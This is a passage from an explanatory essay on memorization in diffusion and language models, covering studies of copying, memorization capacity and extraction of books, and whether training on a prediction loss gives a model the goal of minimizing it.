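If the average error is 0.020 on training pictures and 0.025 on held-out ones, the gap is 25%. Kaiser and Kollmann found that this gap widened with longer training, larger models and smaller datasets. It was widest at intermediate noise levels, where the input still contains some information about the original picture but not enough to determine it.

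They then looked at the models' predictions partway through generation, using a separate neural network to measure similarity. The predictions were more similar to training pictures than to held-out pictures of the same class, and this difference also grew with training and model size. But the similarity to held-out pictures didn't fall. The models were getting better at producing realistic pictures in general while also becoming more biased towards their training pictures.

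Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, found a similar bias toward the training data in finished pictures. Like Kadkhodaie's team, they trained the same network on two datasets with no pictures in common. During one phase of training, the loss on held-out pictures kept falling although the generated pictures were already unusually close to the training data. They attribute this to the order in which networks learn. The coarse structure a network learns early is much the same for either dataset, but the fine details it learns later depend more on the particular pictures.

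Developers often stop training when the held-out loss is at its lowest. These results mean that a model released at that point can still be biased towards its training pictures, without anyone having intended it. The low held-out loss is evidence that the model has learned to handle new pictures, but it doesn't rule out some dependence on the ones it was trained on.

Captions and labels make a model lean further toward copying. Kaiser and Kollmann retrained a model on CIFAR-10 with the pictures sorted into more and more classes, and the gap widened as the classes got narrower. When the model receives a label, the empirical optimum averages only over the training pictures with that label. If a caption belongs to just one picture, the optimum is that picture at every noise level. This probably helps explain why Stable Diffusion could copy despite its enormous training set, since very few training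 pictures may match a very specific caption.

### Is a mosaic still a copy?

*The Metaphysics We Train* (2026), which interprets machine learning through Martin Heidegger's philosophy, uses Kamb and Ganguli's theory to argue that these models only appear to be original. On this account, the model breaks the training data into a dictionary of patches and produces new pictures "merely by mixing and matching" them. An artist might add that a new picture still uses stolen work if its patches were taken without permission.

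Whether an image generator copies or composes arguably depends on the scale at which you count copying. At the scale of one pixel, every picture is a copy, because a pixel in a typical greyscale image has only 256 possible values and any large training set contains all of them. At the scale of the whole picture, a model trained on enough data rarely copies. For patches in between, it depends on what the patch shows. Five pixels of blue sky could come from many different pictures, but even a small signature can be recognised as a particular person's.

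The mosaics are also less like collages than the objection suggests. Kamb and Ganguli proved that each finished pixel has the same value as the centre of some training patch. The rest of the window around it only has to be closer to that patch than to any other training patch. In the black-and-white example, every window along the edge of a stripe contains both colours, which no training patch does. The picture therefore contains new arrangements even at a scale of three pixels.

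Image generators can also combine more than patches of pixels. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) models images and text as hierarchies, with large features built out of smaller ones, and studies how diffusion models assemble new examples from the features they have learned. On this view, a model could use a general concept of a sleeve to generate a new one without copying any particular sleeve from its training data.

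Anyone who says that a model doesn't copy has to choose a measure of similarity, and no measure is neutral. *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2025) points out that most tests compare features picked out by another neural network, so the result depends on which features that network emphasizes. Pham describes a Stable Diffusion output that resembles a training picture of a room but has a different rug and different curtains. A strict test for copying would classify the output as new, but the photographer might disagree.

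The objection is right that the material comes from the training pictures, and that may well affect what a company owes the people who made them. But the source of the material is much weaker as evidence of an intent to reproduce. A system with that intent should prefer the original arrangement to a new one that fits equally well, but a patch mosaic doesn't favour the original. For example, Kamb and Ganguli's formula can produce millions of striped pictures from two plain ones.

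### Novelty as a failure to copy

Like Shah and colleagues, Kamb and Ganguli attribute any originality in these models to their "failure to achieve the very objective they are trained on". A defender of the claim could take this literally and say that the model tries to copy and its new pictures are failed copies. Pham's terminology seems to support this, since he describes training as storing pictures in a memory and new pictures as failed attempts at recall.

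A failed copy should still bear some relation to its original. If two students try to recite different poems and both forget most of the words, they won't end up reciting the same third poem. Yet Kadkhodaie's two networks, which had no training pictures in common, produced nearly identical new faces. This is hard to explain if the faces were failed attempts to copy each network's own training pictures.

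Whether the outcome counts as a failure also depends on the standard. Buchanan and colleagues say that the training objective is "at odds with the stated goal" of diffusion models, which is to approximate the source distribution. A network that learns the slope instead of the staircase, the function that minimizes training loss, has a lower expected loss, which is the measure developers care about.

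Copying doesn't always give the lowest training loss, because a network may be too small to store all its training data. Suppose a network has room for 100 of its 10,000 training pictures. If it stored those, it would restore them perfectly and do badly on the other 9,900. A network of the same size that learned the general pattern would do fairly well on all 10,000, and its training loss could easily be lower. Buchanan and colleagues proposed that training leads to whichever of these two solutions has the lower training loss, and used this to predict the model size at which copying takes over. Their predictions were very accurate, although they tested them on artificial data.

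Bonnaire's networks did start copying when training continued, and this point is harder to answer. If a network is large enough for its dataset, training does push it towards copies, and stopping early only interrupts the process. Someone who wanted copies could use a small dataset and let training run. Companies collect as many pictures as they can, which delays copying, though they presumably do it for quality and variety.

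However, the push toward copying ends when training does. If a network is trained on 1,000 faces and training stops at 200,000 steps, before copying begins, generating a million more faces won't bring it any closer to copying.

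## How much language models memorize and recite

Image generators mostly stop producing copies when they have enough pictures to learn from. Language models, which train on trillions of tokens, likewise recite almost nothing from the typical training text, but they can recite much more from a small number of famous ones. One open model can reproduce nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

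### Telling memory from generalization

A model can output text that it never memorized. It can repeat the word "cat" a thousand times on request, whether or not that string was in its training data. If it gives the right value for 2 to the 100th power, it may have memorized the answer or calculated it. Because output is an ambiguous sign of memorization, *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures memorization by compression instead.

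Any model that predicts text can also compress it. With a standard method called arithmetic coding, a text that the model gives probability p takes up about −log₂ p bits, so a text with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes 10 bits. Morris and colleagues compared the model under study with a reference model, which stands in for general knowledge of the language. A model's "unintended memorization" of a text x is the number of bits it saves compared with the reference:

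$$\text{mem}(x) = \log_2 \frac{\max\{p_{\text{model}}(x),\; p_{\text{ref}}(x)\}}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}$$

Suppose the reference model needs 200 bits to encode a passage and the model being tested needs 140. The tested model has then memorized 60 bits of the passage. If it needs 230 bits, it predicts the passage worse than the reference model does, and the formula gives zero. The formula also gives zero for a sum that both models can work out equally well, as it should, because doing sums is a general skill.

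"Unintended" here only means that the information concerns particular texts instead of general patterns. Nothing in the calculation depends on what anyone intended.

### Filling a model with random strings

To measure how much a model can memorize, Morris and colleagues trained small models on strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. Encoding one of these tokens takes 11 bits, so encoding a string takes 704 bits, and no general knowledge can reduce that. If a trained model can encode a string in fewer bits, the difference must come from having memorized that particular string.

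Models completely memorized sets of strings that were small enough to fit. As the sets grew, the total amount memorized rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per weight across models of different sizes. A model with 6.9 million weights, for example, held about 25 million bits, enough for some 36,000 strings. Storing each weight with twice as many digits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so the models used very little of the extra precision to memorize.

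The version presented in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, as *How much can language models memorize?*, gives the same estimate.

### Real text

Morris and colleagues then repeated the experiment with web pages, cut into stretches of 64 tokens. They removed duplicates twice because cutting the pages would otherwise have left 1–2% of the stretches identical.

As the training set grew, the model memorized more until it reached its capacity, and then it memorized less. Its loss on held-out text rose as the training set approached that capacity and fell quickly once the set exceeded it. One proposed explanation is that a model with no room left for individual texts has to store what the texts have in common.

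They also checked how often a model could complete a training text correctly from its first 32 tokens. With very small training sets, the models completed every text. As the sets grew, the rate fell and levelled off at almost exactly the rate for texts the models had never seen. The texts they could still complete were therefore easy to guess, presumably because they were things like stock phrases and lists.

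A model can hold enough information to recognise a training text even when it can't recite it. In some cases where the models couldn't complete any training texts, a test that guesses from the loss whether a text was in the training data still scored as high as 0.97, where random guessing scores 0.5.

The experiment shows that the direction of training depends on the size of the model and the amount of data. Enlarging the model while keeping the data fixed moves training towards the empirical optimum, which recites its training data, while adding data to a model of fixed size moves training away from that optimum.

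### Two thousandths of a bit per token

Meta trained a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, the model can hold about 28.8 billion bits, or 0.0019 bits per training token.

We can compare this with the number of bits needed to store a passage word for word. Suppose a model with no memory of the passage has a loss of 3 per token, which is about 4.3 bits. To recite the passage with certainty, a model must store about that many bits per token. If the 8-billion-weight model used its whole capacity for recitation, and none for grammar or facts, it could store about 6.7 billion tokens, or 0.04% of its training text, so it cannot copy all of its training data.

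A single novel of 130,000 tokens would take about 560,000 bits to store, or 0.002% of the model's capacity. The model therefore has room for thousands of novels, and the average of 0.0019 bits per token doesn't show whether it stores any.

The estimate of capacity is also uncertain. Morris and colleagues measured it on models with at most 20 million weights, although they checked some related predictions on models with up to 1.5 billion. They describe their figure as a lower bound, since training might not store the strings as efficiently as possible. Earlier researchers using a different method estimated about 2 bits per weight. In the text experiments, the reference model had also trained on the tested texts, among many others, so any of them it memorized would make the estimates of memorization too low. Even at 20 bits per weight, though, the capacity would be about 0.01 bits per token,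 which is too little to store 15 trillion tokens.

### Repetition

Repetition strongly affects which texts a model memorizes. Its effect is hard to isolate in ordinary training data, because a sentence that appears a hundred times may also be simple and easy for any model to learn. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by planting texts in the training data and choosing at random how often each would appear, from 0 to 256 times. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. The planted texts, which included passages from books, invented biographies and test questions, made up less than 0.1% of the data.

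How well the models memorized a text depended on how frequent it was relative to the rest of the corpus. As expected, they memorized more of a text the more often it appeared, but they memorized it less well when the rest of the corpus was larger. A text planted 16 times comes up about once every 6 billion tokens in the smaller corpus and about once every 31 billion in the larger one.

Timing also mattered. When Wei and colleagues planted texts only in the first quarter of training, the finished model did not retain them. Texts planted only in the last quarter were easier to recover than texts spread over the whole run. A model that steadily accumulated copies would not lose the early ones.

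The number of repetitions a model needs to memorize a passage depends on how you measure memory. For planted Wikipedia passages, the larger model trained on the smaller corpus had a measurably lower loss after 4 appearances, but a test of exact recall showed a difference only after 16. Loss is a much more sensitive test, so a study that tests only for recitation will miss a good deal of what a model has stored.

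Wei and colleagues also trained models on differently worded versions of the same biography instead of exact duplicates. These models could still supply the person's details. After many repetitions, the larger one recalled them better than the model trained on exact duplicates when the question gave only the person's name. Varied wording apparently made the facts easier to recall, which suggests that remembering a text's content is partly separate from remembering its wording.

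The form of the training task also affects memorization. In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, Von Arx and Dieudonné (2026) trained two models, each with about 3 billion weights, in a single pass over the same 103 billion tokens. One learned by ordinary next-token prediction. For the other, they rearranged many of the texts so that the model saw the beginning and the end before predicting the middle. The training data included excerpts from old books, each appearing between 1 and 128 times.

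Both models needed many repetitions before they could recite much. With ordinary training, exact recall rose quickly and then levelled off, roughly following the logarithm of the number of repetitions. On a logarithmic curve, going from 64 repetitions to 128 adds only as much recall as going from 8 to 16. With the rearranged texts, recall rose more slowly at first but kept rising steadily. Overall, 3,279 of the tested passages, or about 1%, met the standard for exact recall after ordinary training, compared with 2,230 after training on the rearranged texts.

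The two models learned from the same texts through different imitation objectives and did almost equally well on standard benchmarks, yet one could recite about 50% more passages than the other. Training by imitation therefore doesn't by itself determine how much a model recites.

### Size, and differences between families

Larger models memorize more. In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) compared 20 models with up to 32 billion weights, from six families whose training data is public. They counted a sequence as memorized if the model, given 32 tokens from its training data, produced the next 32 exactly. Within each family, the memorization rate rose by a similar proportion each time the number of weights doubled. Most other sequences scored close to zero, so a model tended to reproduce a sequence either completely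 or hardly at all.

Recitation rates differed much more between model families than within them. StarCoder, which was trained only on computer code, recited nearly 10% of its sequences. The first generation of OLMo, a family of general-purpose research models, had the lowest rate, up to 100 times lower. More capable models didn't necessarily have higher rates. Third-generation OLMo models recited a smaller share of their training data than second-generation models of the same size, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the third generation's larger corpus of about 6 trillion tokens.

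A model with a lower memorization rate can still memorize more text if it is trained on more data. If one model recites 1% of a trillion training tokens and another recites 0.5% of 6 trillion, the second has memorized three times as much. Chen and colleagues report that the number of memorized sequences continued to grow even as the rate fell.

Their comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of corpus size than the *Hubble* experiment, because the model families also differ in their content, design and training. Code is full of standard phrases, and a model might complete many of them correctly without having seen the particular file. Chen and colleagues found that code and other highly structured text made up most of what several families had memorized, about 74% for the largest Pythia model. But in most families, ordinary prose, which is much harder to guess, made up a growing share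 of the memorized text as models got larger.

Models' recall of facts follows a similar pattern to their recall of wording. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) gives a single formula for how well models recall facts, based on model size and the frequency of the topic.

### Learning to memorize

A larger model can clearly hold more, but why it also needs fewer repetitions is less obvious. Part of the reason may be that larger models understand language better, so they have less to memorize in each sentence. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, ruled this out as the whole explanation by using meaningless strings.

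Researchers generated 100,000 strings, each made of 100 random binary digits, and trained models to predict the next digit. They made some strings far more common than others, with the most common appearing 100 times as often as the 100th most common. They counted a string as memorized when the model predicted at least 90% of its digits correctly, compared with the 50% it would get by guessing.

The larger models still memorized strings after fewer presentations, and every model got better at memorizing as training went on. In 12-layer models, a string ten times rarer needed only about a fifth as many presentations. Rare strings tend to reach the 90% mark later in training, when the model memorizes with fewer presentations.

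From this relationship, Nguyen and colleagues worked out how fast the models improved:

1. The string of rank k comes up with a probability proportional to 1/k.
2. It needs a number of presentations proportional to $k^{-0.7}$, so the model memorizes it at a time τ proportional to $k \times k^{-0.7} = k^{0.3}$.
3. Each string receives a 1/k share of all the memorizing done so far, and every string needs the same amount (100 bits). The total done by time τ must therefore be proportional to k, which is $\tau^{1/0.3}$, or about $\tau^{3.3}$.
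4. The rate of memorizing is the slope of that total, so it is proportional to about $\tau^{2.3}$.

Doubling the training time makes each presentation about five times as effective. The improvement eventually stops, but it lasts longer in larger models.

One experiment tested the effect directly by replacing all the strings with new ones partway through training. Accuracy immediately fell to chance, because nothing about the old strings helps predict the new ones. But it recovered much faster than it had risen the first time. The largest one-layer model memorized some of the new strings after training on them once.

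Part of the explanation is that these models, called transformers, have two main kinds of layer with different roles. Attention layers carry information from earlier positions in a text to the current one, and feed-forward layers then process each position separately. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the attention layers gather enough evidence to identify the string, and the feed-forward layers store what comes next in it.

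They tested this by combining parts of the same model from two points in training. After the strings changed and the model learned the new ones, it could no longer recite the old ones. They then restored the feed-forward weights from before the change but kept the new attention weights. Without further training, the combined model did better than chance on the old strings. The memories must therefore have been largely in the feed-forward layers, and attention weights that had since adapted to different strings could still make some use of them.

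The attention layers had learned something that generalized beyond the training strings. A simple classifier using only their output was more than 80% accurate at identifying which of 1,000 completely new strings the model was processing. It was less than 50% accurate using the output of the feed-forward layers. When Nguyen and colleagues disabled attention throughout training, the models failed to learn the training strings.

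These results qualify the argument that a single pass through the data rewards storing only what recurs. Practice at memorizing can carry over to new material, and a model that is good enough at it may store a text the first time it sees it, even if the text never recurs. But the setting is extreme, because a random string offers nothing to learn except the string itself. Language has patterns that lower the loss on many texts at once, and Nguyen and colleagues don't know whether the effect gets stronger or weaker when a model has such patterns to learn. The models that memorized fastest also lost the first set of strings after the change, so they didn't build up a growing store of memorized strings.

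Their strings also gave a lower estimate of capacity, 0.5 to 1 bit per weight. At that rate, the 8-billion-weight model would hold only 4 to 8 billion bits.

### Books that models know almost by heart

Averages over a whole corpus are a poor guide to how much of any particular work a model has memorized. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers used for training. They chose half the books at random and picked the rest by hand, including popular titles and books by authors who were suing Meta.

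Most of the models could recite very little of most of the books. The main exception was Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, which had memorized almost all of the first Harry Potter book and George Orwell's *1984*, along with large parts of several others. The table compares three models on the Harry Potter book and on *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by one of the authors suing Meta. It shows the share of each book in passages that the model would reproduce word for word at least 1 time in 100, and the share in passages it would reproduce at least half the time.

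| Model | Harry Potter, 1 in 100 | Harry Potter, half the time | *Sandman Slim*, 1 in 100 | *Sandman Slim*, half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

The training data for all three models included both books. Across Books3 as a whole, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of the passages. That average could result from memorizing 0.6% of every book, or from memorizing 6 of every 1,000 books in full and nothing from the rest, and authors would have very different complaints in the two cases.

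Cooper and colleagues ruled out lucky guessing by testing books that the models could not have memorized. The Llama models reproduced essentially nothing from books published in 2025, after their training data ended, except copyright notices and popular quotations. Phi 4, whose developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books, could recite a few passages from one of the Books3 titles, including a quotation from the King James Bible and part of a speech by Barack Obama, but those passages appear all over the web. So reciting a long stretch of distinctive prose is good evidence that a model memorized it, unlike producing the easily guessed completions in Morris and colleagues' experiment.

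Size alone doesn't explain the differences. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 49% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, compared with 4% and 6% for two Chinese models of similar size, though they may not have trained on the whole book. For *Sandman Slim*, the smallest model in the table had the highest rate of reliable recall.

Training on more data doesn't always dilute a model's memory of a book. The two Llama models are nearly the same size, and Meta trained the newer one on far more text, yet it recited much more of Harry Potter. A larger corpus may contain more copies of a famous book and more quotations from it, in which case the book doesn't become rarer relative to the rest of the text. Meta may also have given books more weight or repeated them more often during training. Cooper and colleagues say that researchers don't fully understand why models memorize some texts and not others.

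Exact matching also misses recitations with small changes. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) found that OLMo 2 32B could recite 2.57% of the Wikipedia passages they tested when they allowed small differences, compared with 1.42% when they required an exact match. Nguyen and colleagues note that the commercial models behind chatbots can recite long texts too, including much of the first Harry Potter book.

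All of the open models in the book study are now old, and we can't infer from a survey of 200 books how many others a model has memorized. But the study shows that a model can memorize whole books word for word even when its average rate of recitation is below 1%. Such memorization may matter a great deal in court, though whether it shows that the model aims to recite is a separate question.

### Why rare cases have to be remembered

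Vitaly Feldman's argument about rare categories gives a reason for memorization besides repetition and spare capacity: a learner can't tell which of its one-off examples will prove useful, so it does best to remember them all. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, worked out how much accuracy is at stake. He considered programs that assign labels, such as the name of the object in a picture. In his definition, a program has memorized the label of example i to the extent that having the example in the training set helps it get that example right:

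$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[\text{correct on } i \mid i \text{ included}] - \Pr[\text{correct on } i \mid i \text{ left out}]$$

Suppose a program labels an odd photograph of a heron correctly 95% of the time if it trained on that photograph and 20% of the time if it didn't. The score is the difference, 0.75, so the program has mostly memorized the label. If training on other photographs of herons lets it label this one just as well, the score is zero.

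Feldman's argument depends on data having a long tail, meaning that rare cases together make up a large share of the data. For example, pictures of birds show many species from different angles and in different surroundings, and many of these combinations will appear only once in the training set.

Remembering a single example helps only a tiny amount, but the gains add up. Imagine a million training examples, of which 170,000 are the only one of their kind. Suppose half of these belong to kinds that each make up a millionth of the source distribution, and the other half belong to kinds a hundred times rarer. If the learner can handle a kind only by remembering its one example, then remembering all 170,000 lets it handle about 8.6% of all new cases, which it would otherwise get wrong. Nearly all of that gain comes from the more common half, but the learner had to remember both halves to get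 it.

Feldman did a similar calculation for 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 kinds, with frequencies that fall off as word frequencies do. About 17% of the examples were the only one of their kind. A learner that failed to fit them would have an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than that of the best possible learner.

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, looked for this effect in real networks by training 2,000 of them on random selections from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They gave each picture a memorization score, which is how much more likely networks were to label it correctly when it was in their training data than when it was not. About 32% of the training pictures scored at least 0.3. Removing those pictures lowered accuracy on new pictures by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing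 the same number at random.

That difference is modest, but they also found 1,462 test pictures, about 3% of the test set, that depended noticeably on particular memorized training pictures. Of these, 1,298 depended on just one training picture. The test picture and the training picture it depended on usually looked alike, as you would expect if the network had learned a rare kind of object from its only example.

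*When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* describes tasks in which an accurate learner must store nearly everything about many of its individual examples, not just their labels. This includes details that turn out to be irrelevant, because with only one example of a kind, the learner can't tell which details define the kind and which are accidental. For example, if the only member of a species you have seen had a torn wing, you can't be sure that the tear isn't a marking.

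With more examples of a kind, a learner needs to store less irrelevant detail, because the accidental details change from one example to the next. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, calculated how quickly the amount falls. In one of their tasks, it is roughly inversely proportional to the number of examples, so ten examples cut it to about a tenth. In another, each additional example cuts it to about a quarter of its previous level. They argue that language modelling involves many small problems like these, because a model has to identify which kind of context it is in before it can predict the next token.

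A language model that sees an obscure composer's birthplace once will predict later texts about her better if it has memorized that fact. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) adds that memorizing rare cases can also help a model handle new combinations of them. For instance, a model that has memorized what an unusual instrument looks like might recognize it in a setting where the model has never seen it.

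The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) notes that it is unclear how far the mathematical results apply to ordinary data. The proofs about storing whole examples assume that different kinds of examples are unrelated, which isn't true of language. A model that knows a lot about composers can probably tell that a composer's birthplace matters and the exact wording of the sentence stating it doesn't. That would fit the goldfish loss experiments, in which models lost most of their long recitations but remained about as useful.

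Feldman's argument therefore supports storing rare facts more than reciting rare texts. The books that models have memorized best, such as Harry Potter, are also poor examples of it, because the argument is about cases that appear once and Harry Potter is one of the most quoted books in the world.

### Does scale lead towards copying?

Developers can scale up a model by adding weights, which gives it more capacity for each training token, or by adding data, which gives it less. If they increase both in proportion, the capacity per token stays the same.

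Morris and colleagues say that all contemporary language models train on at least 100 tokens per weight, which leaves room to store at most 0.036 bits per token. One model with 8 billion weights had almost 1,900 tokens per weight. If recitation needs 4.3 bits per token, as it might, either figure allows a model to store less than 1% of its training text word for word. For the average text, training at this scale therefore leaves a model very far from the empirical optimum, and the gap widens as the corpus grows faster than the model.

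Larger models are more likely to reproduce the texts repeated most often in their training data. At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 70 billion weights could hold about 250 billion bits, and a novel would take up around 0.0002% of that. A famous book needs the same amount of space in a larger model, which has more capacity and may have been trained on more copies of the book. Larger models also need fewer repetitions to memorize a text. We should therefore expect the number of works a model can recite to grow with its size, unless developers prevent it, even if those works make up a shrinking share of the training data.

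Language models would be more likely to memorize the average text if developers ran short of new writing and trained ever larger models on many passes over the same data. The models would then be more like an image generator trained on a small dataset. Developers have their own reason to limit this repetition, though. Wei and colleagues cite experiments in which a language model's performance could get significantly worse once heavily repeated text made up more than about 3% of its training data.

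## Whether being trained to predict gives a model that goal

A model that can recite nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* has stored the book, but it may not be trying to recite it, just as the woman with the jingle was not trying to learn an advertisement. The conclusion that the model itself has an aim depends on premise 3, that a system trained on a loss acquires the aim of minimising it.

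### Training objectives and learned goals

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and his co-authors distinguish the base objective, which a training program uses to adjust a system, from the mesa-objective, which is any objective the finished system pursues. A system has a mesa-objective only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well by some standard it contains. Many well-designed things work without such a search, such as a bottle cap, which keeps water in because people designed it to.

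Premise 3 is true only if training produces a system that pursues a goal and that goal is a low loss. The program that learned to play CoinRun may well have pursued a goal, but it was to reach the end of the level, not to get the coin.

There is no obvious reason why imitation training would give a model the goal of achieving a low loss. Suppose two models both give "stove" a probability of 0.9 as the next word. One contains a step that amounts to "I want a low loss, so what comes next?", and the other just works out what comes next. Both get the same loss, so training doesn't favor the model with the extra step, which uses some of the model's capacity without changing the answer.

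Alex Turner made a similar argument about reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and a training program strengthens whatever earned a reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argues that reward is a tool for changing the system, and that the system needn't come to want it. A dog given biscuits for sitting may come to sit out of habit. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues look for models that do pursue reward, but they accept Turner's point that a model can reliably earn high reward without having any concept of reward.

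If anything, the point is stronger for a training loss. A dog tastes the biscuit it is rewarded with, but a language model never receives its loss, which the training program computes outside the model. But Turner's argument only removes a reason to believe premise 3. A model could still end up pursuing a low loss, so it helps to look at what other optimising processes have produced.

### The comparison with evolution

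Scott Alexander argues in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, on Astral Codex Ten, that people who call a language model "just a next-token predictor" confuse the process that shaped it with what goes on inside it. He draws his examples from evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet somebody doing a maths problem isn't thinking about descendants. A monk can take a vow of celibacy using a brain that evolved because it helped his ancestors reproduce.

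Alexander admits that the comparison is slightly off, because evolution corresponds to the company that designs the model. He thinks next-token prediction is closer to predictive coding, the theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input and adjusting itself when it is wrong. If the theory is right, a child learns addition partly by predicting what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but an adult adding up a bill isn't trying to predict anything.

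He also describes Anthropic's research on how its model Claude predicts line breaks in text. The model represents quantities such as the current character count as positions on spiral curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the curves. Predicting a line break is a next-token prediction task, but the mechanism looks like a strange way of counting rather than a wish to predict well. This is only an illustration from one mechanism in one model, and such a wish could be elsewhere in the weights.

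Evolution is a good counterexample to the claim that an optimising process must pass on its own criterion to its products. It is a weaker argument that its products have no related goals, because evolution gave people hunger, lust and love for their children, all of which helped them reproduce. Imitation training could likewise leave a model with a drive that usually lowers the loss, such as a preference for fluent text. Backpropagation might also pass on its criterion more faithfully than evolution did, which favours premise 3, because it adjusts every weight directly, whereas evolution had to work through a genome much too small to specify what a brain knows. But backpropagation still adjusts the weights according to the probabilities they produce, and a model that wants a low loss can produce the same probabilities as one that doesn't.

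Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) draw a different lesson from biology in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, comparing the view that LLMs just predict the next token with the view that evolution is only about genes. They argue that next-token prediction assembles the sentences but doesn't explain everything about the result. For example, a system trained to answer questions about baseball and one trained to give baking advice both predict tokens, so prediction alone can't explain why the baseball system answers questions about no-hitters in the 1970s well and questions about whisking eggs badly.

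They also argue that a thing's function can change. Play-Doh was a wallpaper cleaner until children started playing with it and the manufacturer began adding colours and moulds. WD-40 was made to displace water, and people use it as a lubricant, but the company has hardly changed the product to suit them, so on this account its function is still to displace water. Commercial chatbots are more like Play-Doh, since developers keep adjusting the same weights to make the model answer questions and give advice. The argument doesn't apply to a base model that has had no later training, which would still have the function of predicting text. But a thing can have a function without having an aim, as a wallpaper cleaner does.

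### The training task leaves marks

The best evidence that training on next-token prediction has a lasting effect on a model comes from tasks unrelated to prediction. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a model trained to predict internet text should do better when the right answer is a probable piece of text, even if the task has only one right answer and probability shouldn't matter.

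One of their tasks was decoding a shift cipher, in which every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. They prepared three sets of sentences. The most probable sentences, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?", came from a news site. For the second set, they swapped in unlikely words of the same length, giving "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" For the least probable set, they shuffled the words of the second set's sentences. GPT-4 decoded some sets better than others, although a person who knows how to shift letters could decode all three equally well.

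| Task for GPT-4 | What varied | Accuracy, probable case | Accuracy, improbable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a 13-place cipher | The answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | The answer | 97% | 53% |
| Encoding into the same cipher | The input | 21% | 11% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | How common the variant is | 42% | 23% |

GPT-4 could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of the correct 490.2.

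McCoy and colleagues explain the effect of the answer's probability with Bayes' rule. The best answer is the one that maximises

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{answer})\,P(\text{answer})$$

If the model could decode perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every wrong answer, and the second factor wouldn't matter. A real model decodes imperfectly. Suppose that, as far as it can tell, an odd but correct sentence fits the coded message 20 times better than a fluent wrong one, and that the fluent sentence is 100 times more likely as a piece of English. The fluent sentence then wins by 5 to 1. (They don't claim that a model carries out this calculation, only that its behaviour should look as if it did.)

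McCoy, Yao and colleagues first tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both of which are long out of date. A year later they tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to reason step by step before it answers. It did much better overall, but its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 92% for the most probable answers to 47% for the least probable (*When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, 2024).

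Task rarity affected o1-preview much less. It sorted ordinary lists about as well in reverse alphabetical order as in alphabetical order, and a difference appeared only when every word began with the letter i. It scored 99.9% when making acronyms from the second letters of words and 100% when using first letters, but it used far more hidden reasoning tokens for second letters.

That result is also from 2024, so current models may score differently. Today's models can write and run a short program to decode a cipher, which is one of the remedies McCoy's team suggested. The effect may persist where no program can supply the answer. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) sets up a cipher task in which the input gives no real evidence for any particular shift, so the model's choices reflect its baseline preference. If current models still have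 a bias towards probable text, it should be easiest to find in this sort of task.

This is evidence that the training task leaves a disposition behind, and a defender of premise 3 can fairly cite it. McCoy's team even call their approach "teleological", from the Greek word for a goal. But they compare the effect to human back pain, which biologists trace partly to a body plan that evolved for walking on four legs, and people with back pain aren't trying to walk that way.

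The bias also doesn't favour the training data in particular. Given "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" in a cipher with a 12-place shift, GPT-4 decoded it as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." This output is fluent English but presumably not a passage the model had memorized. The error favoured likely text in general, as you'd expect from a model that had learned the source distribution.

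### Predictor, simulator or store

People who accept that training has a lasting effect on a model still disagree about what it produces. If it produces a store of passages, the model copies whenever a prompt matches one of them. This account fits the Harry Potter results well, but it is incomplete, because the store has room for well under 1% of the training text and most prompts match nothing in it. Even where the account fits, it gives the model no more of an aim than a tape recorder has. The popular comparison with parrots is also slightly inaccurate because, as Grzankowski and colleagues point out, a parrot mimics sounds and doesn't predict words.

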